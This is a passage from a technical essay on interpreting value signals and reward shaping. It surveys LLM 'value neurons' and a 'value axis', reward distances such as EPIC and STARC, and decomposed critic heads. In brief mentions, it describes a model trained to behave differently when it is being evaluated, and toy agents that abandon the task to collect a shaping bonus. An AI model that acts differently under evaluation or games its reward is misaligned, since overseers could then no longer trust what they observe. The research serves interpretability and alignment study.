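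The reward in these experiments was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the task reward and the training reward were the same. If a designer added a length penalty, the algorithm would fit the probe to the penalised reward, probably with similar success. The probe's accuracy would not show whether the model had previously represented correctness, the penalised reward or neither.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked where such information is located. They trained a small network to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model's answer would be correct. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that fewer than 1% of the inputs were enough to make the prediction. They call the remaining coordinates of the hidden state "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to the value of a stimulus.

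To test whether the model needs these coordinates, researchers set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and gave the model 500 maths problems from the MATH500 benchmark. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random 1% | 1% chosen by a next-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
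| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

Setting the layer-2 value neurons to zero also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning benchmarks, but changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall. These neurons therefore matter a great deal for this model's reasoning. But this doesn't show that the model uses them as an estimate of success, because damage to any part that reasoning depends on would have a similar effect. A more specific test would raise and lower the neurons' activations and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to continue. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work.

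They also describe the experiments as preliminary and list two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might just be those with unusually large activations, which a network can depend on for many purposes. Additional controls in layer 2 partly address the second confound. Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy to 37.0%, while zeroing four other kinds of unusually large or influential component lowered it to 65.8% at worst.

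Question length alone predicted success surprisingly well. Before the model started its answer, the value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for question length. For one of the four models, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks, even though Xu and colleagues reported the value neurons' results at the pruning level that worked best.

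The most important result for identifying a training reward comes from comparing two trained models with their base model, from before any reinforcement learning. The top 1% of coordinates in the base model overlapped with those in each trained model far more than chance would predict. The number of shared coordinates divided by the number in either set was about 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. The base model had mostly learned to predict text, and no one had yet rewarded it for correct answers. Its activations evidently already contained information about the likelihood of success, and training on the labels led the probe to use it.

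Xu and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. They call the coordinates it depends on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. To make the labels, they had the model finish the answer several times from each paragraph break, measured how often it was right, and kept only changes of more than 0.3 in this rate. Using the probe to choose between four possible continuations at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 63.5% for a score based on the log-ratio between the trained and base models.

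Each of these labels is the new chance of success multiplied by γ, minus the old chance of success, which is the form of potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential. The only reward in the labels is for the final answer, so this probe would not detect a bonus the model had received before that answer.

### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that separates being on the right track from not yet being on it. They did this without training a probe on correctness.

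The researchers started with 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns so that the player would discover the rule at a chosen point and follow it from then on. For the first paragraph after the discovery, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all the conversations.

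They score a piece of text by how closely its activations align with the axis. This score separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 rules that they had not used to construct the axis. But the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly reflect position. The test on new rules doesn't exclude this, but results from mathematics and programming make position less likely to be the whole explanation.

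On competition mathematics problems, readings on the axis were higher when the model said its answer was correct. When the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, readings were higher when the model answered "no". Readings were lower in solutions where the model changed course, and dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait". They were usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it. One of the clearest differences was between ordinary code and code whose variables had all been renamed to single letters. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so the axis does not measure correctness alone.

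Adding a positive multiple of the axis to the model's activations made it more likely to predict that a partial solution would turn out to be correct, and less likely to change course. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Adding a negative multiple made it express more self-doubt and fill its code with rambling explanations. Jiang and colleagues report that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found a related direction in models trained with reinforcement learning, with similar effects on backtracking and stated confidence.

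In the experiment most relevant to shaping, Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model for an arbitrary choice. They used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The copies chose their word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. Nothing in the training referred to the value axis, but when the researchers placed each listed word in the model's reply, the preferred word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, compared with 21% before training. The change went in this direction for 44 of the 50 words. In ordinary sentences, the axis reading for the preferred word also rose, by about 25 times as much as for other words.

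The researchers then gave 20 of these models programming problems and asked them to use the preferred word in function and variable names. The models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Using other words did not have this effect. Eleven models trained to avoid a word wrote longer, more heavily commented code when they had to use it.

Whether a trained preference has distorted a signal of task success depends on the setting. When the model chooses from a list, "grapefruit" is the choice it was trained to make, so a high reading is accurate. In a programming problem, the variable's name does not affect whether the program works, so the higher reading is a mistake if the axis normally reflects expected success. The missing comments suggest that this mistake affects behaviour.

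The models may instead have written shorter code because the preferred word was the complete answer in training, which could have taught them to be brief after using it. Researchers could test this by removing the axis's component from the activations while the model uses the word. If the comments returned, the axis would be responsible for their absence.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as confidence in the model's own course of action, not as a measure of how desirable a word is. When the preferred word was in the user's list instead of the model's reply, training hardly changed how often it scored highest on the axis (19.3% before and 20.2% after, in ten models). Raising a listed word's value on the axis also didn't make the unmodified model choose that word more often.

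A second direction behaved more like a measure of desirability. The researchers built this "boundary axis" by comparing paragraphs written after the first positive feedback with the paragraph just before it. After training, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both the list and the reply. When the axis was added to a word in the list, the unmodified model chose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Two directions from the same set of conversations therefore indicated different preferences, and the value axis would have been the wrong one to use for predicting the model's choice.

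Even in the reply, the value axis detects preferences poorly. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in little more than a third of trials, although the models chose that word in nearly nine out of ten. The experiment also had no separate task reward during training, so it resembles training on a bonus alone more than adding a bonus to a task reward.

Other training can also change readings on the axis. Before one model replied, its readings tended to be low for politically sensitive questions and high for requests to extract facts from a text, but the base model didn't show this pattern. Another model, trained to write type hints only when it was being evaluated, had higher readings for prompts that signalled an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success. An observer with only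 the reading can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Length penalties and step rewards

None of these language-model experiments compared a model trained with a known length penalty or step-by-step reward to a matched model trained without it. That comparison would be the natural test for distortion by added reward, but it would require more than a probe for correctness.

An answer's length is predictable enough to be a serious alternative to correctness as an explanation of what a probe detects. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats remaining length as a value function. Each token has a reward of −(1 − γ), so if L tokens remain, the discounted return is −(1 − γᴸ). With γ = 0.999, this is −0.18 for 200 tokens and −0.63 for 1,000. The researchers trained separate models, rather than probes of a frozen network, to predict the return at every token. From the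 question alone, the largest model predicted the length of an answer with an average error of 9.8% in mathematics and 17.1% in instruction following. The paper also cites earlier work by Piotrowski and co-authors that forecast remaining length from a frozen model's hidden states.

If researchers use least squares to fit one linear probe for correctness and another for length on the same activations, the probe for any weighted sum of correctness and length is the same weighted sum of the two probes. A model whose activations contain both kinds of information will therefore have a direction that predicts correctness minus a length penalty, even if it was never penalised for length, so finding that direction isn't evidence of how the model was trained.

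An invented example shows which questions would be useful for a test. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs 0.0005.

| Question | Chance of a correct answer | Tokens | Expected training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Hard proof | 0.30 | 1,000 | −0.20 |
| Long but routine calculation | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.20 |
| Obscure one-word fact | 0.20 | 10 | 0.195 |

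The sum and the proof rank in the same order by chance of success and by expected training reward, so comparing them can't distinguish the two measures. Comparing the calculation with the obscure fact can, because their chances of success are very different but their expected training rewards are almost equal.

Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and apply the value axis to both. They would need to build the axis the same way for each copy, without fitting it to either reward. If the penalty had distorted the signal, the gap between the readings for the calculation and the fact would be smaller in the penalised copy. They would also need to check that both copies answered equally well, since a real loss of ability would lower the readings too. Steering along the axis could then show whether the signal affected how readily the model continued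 a long solution.

A smaller gap would not necessarily be an error. If the designer wants short answers, the penalty is part of the task reward. If it is there only to reduce computing costs during training, it is an auxiliary bonus with a negative sign, and it can change which answers are best. Zhang and colleagues also propose using their length value as a potential, which would provide a signal about length at every token without creating a lasting preference for short answers.

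The effect of step-by-step rewards would depend on their form. Suppose a checker gives 0.1 for each acceptable paragraph and a correct final answer earns 1. Two unfinished solutions each have a 60% chance of ending correctly, but the first needs one more paragraph and the second needs six. If there is no discounting and the checker accepts every paragraph, the expected remaining rewards are 0.7 and 1.2. A correctness probe should give 0.6 for both, but an internal signal that included the step rewards would be higher for the second solution.

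If the reward for each paragraph is instead the change in the chance of success, the reward is potential-based. If the potential also returns to 0 at the end, the expected remaining training reward is about 0 throughout both solutions, for the same reason that the corridor's critic could output 0 in every cell. A probe trained on correctness could still output 60% for each solution.

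## Separating shaping from task reward before reading

An observer can avoid many of these mistakes by accounting for added reward before interpreting anything. Some methods work on reward functions and cancel potential-based shaping even when the potential is unknown. Others work on critics and learn a separate value estimate for each part of the training reward. The critic methods need a record of those parts, but they can also reveal a bonus.

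### A distance that ignores potentials

An observer who has inferred a reward from behaviour, or calculated one from an accurate Q-function, can check whether it expresses the task by measuring its EPIC distance from the task reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Adding potential-based shaping or a constant to either reward, or multiplying either by a positive number, doesn't change the distance. Subtracting one reward from the other won't help, because a large potential makes two equivalent rewards look very different.

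The calculation first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for moves that start in s, and M is the average of m over all states. Both averages use randomly paired states, so they include moves the environment doesn't allow.

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the reward for every move out of s by Φ(s). This lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way. The remaining terms depend only on the average potential, and the γM term removes them.

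The corridor with a potential of −2 in cell 1 shows the cancellation in numbers. Treat the exit as a fifth state, with a task reward of 1 for entering it from any cell and 0 for any move that starts there. Under the task reward, m is 0.2 for every cell and M is 0.16. Under the shaped reward, m is 1.84 for cell 1 and −0.16 for the other cells, and M is 0.2. For a move right from cell 1, the standard forms are:

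Task reward: 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.16 = −0.164

Shaped reward: 2 + 0.9 × (−0.16) − 1.84 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.164

| Move | Task reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.164 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.164 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.164 |
| Right from cell 4, to the exit | 1 | 1 | 0.656 |
| The other four moves | 0 | 0 | −0.164 |

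EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the two forms rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. In this example it is 0. If the designer instead adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3, the distance over the eight possible moves is 0.063, because the bonus doesn't cancel.

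In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that looked very different. Two other rewards were 0.27 apart, even though they had the same best policy when every move succeeded. One of them heavily penalized falling off a cliff, so its best policy changed once the agent could slip. Watching an agent that could not slip would not have revealed the difference.

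They also used several methods to learn rewards for a maze, then trained new agents on them. Rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced near-expert agents, while rewards at distances above 0.5 produced poor ones. The ranking was similar in a second maze with the wall moved.

Gleave and colleagues use the distance to prove an upper bound on how much reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The bound is loose in the corridor, where it is several hundred times the distance although no policy can lose more than 1.

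The distance also depends on which moves are in the sample. The researchers showed this with a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a distant "mirage", which gave more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when the sample came from random play. The distance rose to 0.397 with a mixture of random and expert play, which reached the mirage more often. Agents trained on this reward did as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards.

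### Repairs to the distance

EPIC evaluates a reward on impossible moves, such as a jump from cell 1 to the exit. This is harmless when the designer wrote the reward as a formula, but a learned reward can return almost anything for a move absent from its training data. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) showed the problem in a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls. They fitted one network directly to a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the network's output did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward, yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.69.

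Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to average over moves that are possible or nearly possible. It gave a distance of 0.028 for the same network. In a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than a fitted reward, although agents trained on the preference-based reward earned 33 per episode, compared with 82 for the fitted one. DARD ranked the two correctly. DARD is less reliable where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

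Missing data can also leave part of the potential in a reward's standard form. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 ordered pairs of squares but fewer than 400 single-step moves, and a sample may contain only some of those. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) simulated a reward that consisted of a constant and a random potential, so its standard form should always have been 0. EPIC's formula gave exactly 0 when the sample included every move. The standard deviation of its results was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The paper's own distance adds four averages over moves that follow on from the sampled ones, which cancel most of the leftover potential. In tests that ranged from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II, it was better than EPIC and DARD at telling apart rewards inferred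 from different agents.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC on theoretical grounds. Two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance, and a small EPIC distance does not rule out a loss that is large compared with the difference between the best and worst policies. The paper proposes a family of distances that avoids both faults. A STARC distance is small exactly when the worst possible loss, relative to the same difference, is small.

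One member of the family puts rewards in standard form by fixing a policy, such as choosing moves at random, and calculating its value function V under each reward:

C(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

This is the policy's advantage function, although Skalse and colleagues don't call it that. Potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so it doesn't affect the standard form. The calculation then scales both standard forms to the same size and measures the distance between them.

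Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. It was much less accurate in a continuous robot-arm task, where the researchers had to estimate it from samples. The distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself should have been 0 but was about 0.9, while the distance to a random reward was about 1.4. The order of the candidates was still right, but someone who saw only the 0.9 would have concluded that shaping had changed the goal.

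The next table applies EPIC and STARC to the corridor, with STARC distances halved so that both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Added to the task reward | EPIC | STARC | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | Leave |
| Bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3 | 0.063 | 0.146 | Leave |
| Bonus of 0.18 | 0.117 | 0.315 | Leave |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.362 | Pace forever |

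The best policy changes at a bonus of 0.19, but neither distance jumps there, because both compare rewards across many moves or policies, while the change depends only on which policy is best. A distance of 0 is good evidence that all the added reward was potential-based. If the distance is positive, something else was added, but an observer still has to work out the best policy, or watch the agent, to find out whether the goal changed.

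### Searching for a simpler equivalent

These distances are most useful to someone who already has a task reward to compare with. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, start with a single reward function and try to make it easier to read. They add potential-based shaping of their own, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and adjust Φ by gradient descent to make the result as simple as possible. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so the reward can be a formula or a neural network.

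Two costs measure how simple a reward is. The sparsity cost is the average absolute value of the reward, or a logarithmic version of it. A low sparsity cost usually means few moves have a reward far from zero. The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one move to the next, so a low cost means the reward varies gradually over time.

Jenner and Gleave used a 10-by-10 grid where the original reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They added shaping to it from three different potentials: the distance from the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. In each case, the search recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked when the original reward was not sparse and favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

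Preprocessing worked much less well on rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations. In the grid, a reward learned from preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. A reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, preprocessing made the learned rewards considerably simpler but again left noise. When the researchers shaped the true reward in simple ways, the same preprocessing recovered it without noise. The noise in the learned rewards is therefore probably real error, which the shaping had made harder to see.

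Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, earlier showed why it helps to simplify a reward before examining it. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. In one grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The saliency map for a learned reward suggested that the network's output depended little on where the goal had been before the move. The researchers guessed that it depended only on whether a goal was still visible afterwards, since the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. When they removed the goal from the image altogether, the network output nearly 1.

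The next experiment used a grid with two goals, one of which always remained visible. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Yet agents trained on it did almost as well at the task as agents trained on the true reward. The map had correctly shown what the network responded to, but this made no difference to behaviour. It would matter in a grid with an object that deleted all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

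Similarly, a reward network for the video game Seaquest relied on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the network's output became noisy, but agents trained on the noisy reward still played reasonably well. Potential-based shaping should produce similar false alarms. In the corridor with a potential of −2 in cell 1, a saliency map of the raw reward would highlight cell 1, although that cell has no bearing on the best policy.

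### When the simplest reward is the wrong one

Jenner and Gleave don't claim that simplicity identifies the true goal, and the corridor shows why an observer shouldn't assume it does. The absolute values of the task rewards for the eight possible moves sum to 1. Using the optimal values as the potential leaves only the four penalties for moving left, whose absolute values sum to 0.588, the lowest total any potential can achieve. The search would therefore return these penalties, and the logarithmic version of the objective also ranks them as simpler than the task reward.

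The search's result depends on the corridor's length. With seven cells or fewer, it returns the penalties for moving left. With eight or more, there are enough penalties to total more than 1, so it returns the task reward. This fits the good results in the much larger 10-by-10 grid, but a reader can't treat the result as the agent's goal without considering how the environment's size affected it.

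As in the pole-balancing experiments, two rewards with the same standard form can train very different agents. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through a gap in either a wall or a strip of lava. The agents could see only part of the grid and had no memory. The potential was based on either the shortest-path or straight-line distance to the goal, and was 0 when an episode ended in the goal or lava.

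With lava and a seven-by-seven view, all ten agents with the shortest-path potential learned the task, and they learned faster than agents without shaping. With a wall and a five-by-five view, all ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with a shortest-path potential never did. Those three went round in loops until time ran out.

The potential was negative until the end of an episode, so discounting gave the agent a small reward for standing still. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out had a higher undiscounted total reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this was the cause of the failures and raised the potential so that the agent received a small penalty for standing still. Two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

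The straight-line potential more than doubled the rate of deaths in lava early in training. Entering lava raised the potential to 0, so that step earned an immediate reward, even though it gave no advantage over the whole episode. An observer who removed the potential from the training reward would correctly describe the designer's intention in all these cases, but would not predict which agents loop or die.

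The distances and the search for a simpler reward also cannot remove a bonus. Keeping the bonus is right in one sense, because it can change which policy is best. But when the total reward is the only input, neither method can identify which part of what remains is the task reward. In the same experiments, twenty agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal, with no deduction for moving away, and none learned to reach it. Preprocessing would leave that bonus mixed with the task reward.

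### One value estimate for each reward

If the designer has kept the parts of the reward separate, a critic can learn a value estimate for each. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how to do this with a wide range of actor-critic methods. The critic gets one output, or *head*, for each part. Each head learns in the usual way but from its own part only, and the algorithm adds their estimates, weighted if necessary, to train the actor.

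The heads add up correctly because an average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If R = R₁ + R₂, then for any policy:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

All the heads must estimate value under the same policy, the one the agent follows. The task head therefore estimates how much task reward the agent will get by behaving as it does, not how well it could do at the task.

The table gives the correct outputs for the corridor with a bonus b for entering cell 3.

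| Cell | Task head, b = 0.1 | Bonus head, b = 0.1 | Task head, b = 0.2 | Bonus head, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.947 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.053 |

Unlike an ordinary critic, the task head ranks cell 3 above cell 2 when b = 0.1. When b = 0.2, it outputs 0 in every cell, so the change in goal is immediately visible.

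Separate value heads also isolate the effect of potential-based shaping. The shaping head learns −Φ(s), so if the potential is −2 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 2 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The task head's output doesn't depend on the potential, even when the potential makes the total value 0 everywhere.

Researchers had used the same idea to explain single decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Juozapaitis, Erwig and their colleagues with two kinds of explanation. A *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's Q-values from another's, separately for each part of the reward. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens that list to the few parts needed to justify the choice. These are the Q-values in cell 4:

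| Bonus | Move | Task head | Bonus head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Right, to the exit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Left | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | Right, to the exit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Left | 0 | 1.053 | 1.053 |

With the larger bonus, moving left is better by 0.053 in total. The difference explanation splits this into a loss of 1 in task reward and a gain of 1.053 in bonuses, so the agent gives up the whole task for slightly more bonus reward. From the total alone, the choice of direction would seem hardly to matter.

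Researchers have given exploration bonuses their own value heads since at least 2018, when Burda and colleagues gave a critic one head for the game's score and another for a novelty bonus based on prediction error. This let them discount the two at different rates. Soft actor-critic rewards the actor for keeping its choices random, and MacGlashan and colleagues' main algorithm, SAC-D, adapts it by similarly giving that reward a separate head.

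Splitting the critic makes it harder to train, because it has to learn several predictions instead of one. In a comparison on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each, a simple version of SAC-D did considerably worse than the original soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, and the simple version chose the lower estimate separately for every head. Taking all the heads from whichever critic had the lower total worked better.

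A second change reduced conflicts between the heads' updates to the layers they share. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed the original algorithm overall and did much better at walking over obstacles, though its scores varied more. Without the second change, it did worse than every other version at controlling a four-legged robot. These results suggest that designers can separate the rewards without making the agent worse, but they don't measure how accurate each head is.

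### How much each reward affects a decision

A large output from a head doesn't mean that its reward affects what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define a reward's *influence* in a state as the distance between the best action with that reward included and the best action without it:

influence of part i = ‖ π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s) ‖

Here π* is the best policy for the full reward and π*₋ᵢ is the best policy after removing part i. Finding a new best policy for every part would take too long, so the practical method is to remove one head from the total and measure how much this changes the direction in which training would push the actor's next choice.

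Potential-based shaping has no influence by this measure, however large the potential is. Its head outputs −Φ(s) for every action in a state, so removing the head can't change which action is best. This follows from the shaping identities. More generally, a reward component can add a lot of value but have little influence, which MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate with an invented reward that adds almost the same large amount for every action.

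Since the corridor has only two moves, we can measure a head's influence by checking whether removing it changes which move is better. In cell 4 with b = 0.1, removing the bonus head changes nothing, because moving right is better either way. With b = 0.2, removing it switches the better move from left to right. Influence therefore changes abruptly when the goal changes, unlike the reward distances.

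A reward with low influence can still be harmful. If two bonuses favour pacing and either is enough to keep the agent inside, removing one at a time changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence. An observer would have to remove both together to see their effect. The practical version of the measure also relies on Q-values for actions that the agent rarely takes. An agent that has paced for most of its training may have a poor estimate of the value of leaving.

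### What the heads leave out

The main requirement is to know the parts of the reward and record them separately. This was easy in the eight control tasks because the programs already calculated the reward as a sum. It is harder when the training reward is a single network fitted to people's preferences, since the network may have learned to reward partial progress as well as the goal. Someone would also have to separate the parts of the self-driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined.

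Someone also has to decide which parts of the reward belong to the task. In a simulated Moon landing, the separate rewards include one for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and shaping for staying upright and moving slowly. Whether fuel matters in itself depends on what the designer wants, which no value estimate can reveal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as the one above, says that splitting up rewards may help non-experts understand a decision, but that further steps are needed before they can act on the explanation.

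Someone given an already trained agent can still fit new heads to recordings of its play, if the recordings include each part of the reward. OpenAI Five's predictor of winning was close to such a head for the task reward. These heads predict the reward the agent's behaviour will earn, but they are not evidence of what its original critic learned.

Even heads that the agent had from the start are part of the critic, so they may not reflect what the actor has learned. The CoinRun agent that kept running through a permeable wall showed that an actor and a critic can learn different things. An accurate task head would also give the same output for a corridor agent that had learned to reach the exit as for one that had learned to keep moving right. We could tell these two agents apart only by changing the corridor, such as by moving the exit to the other end.
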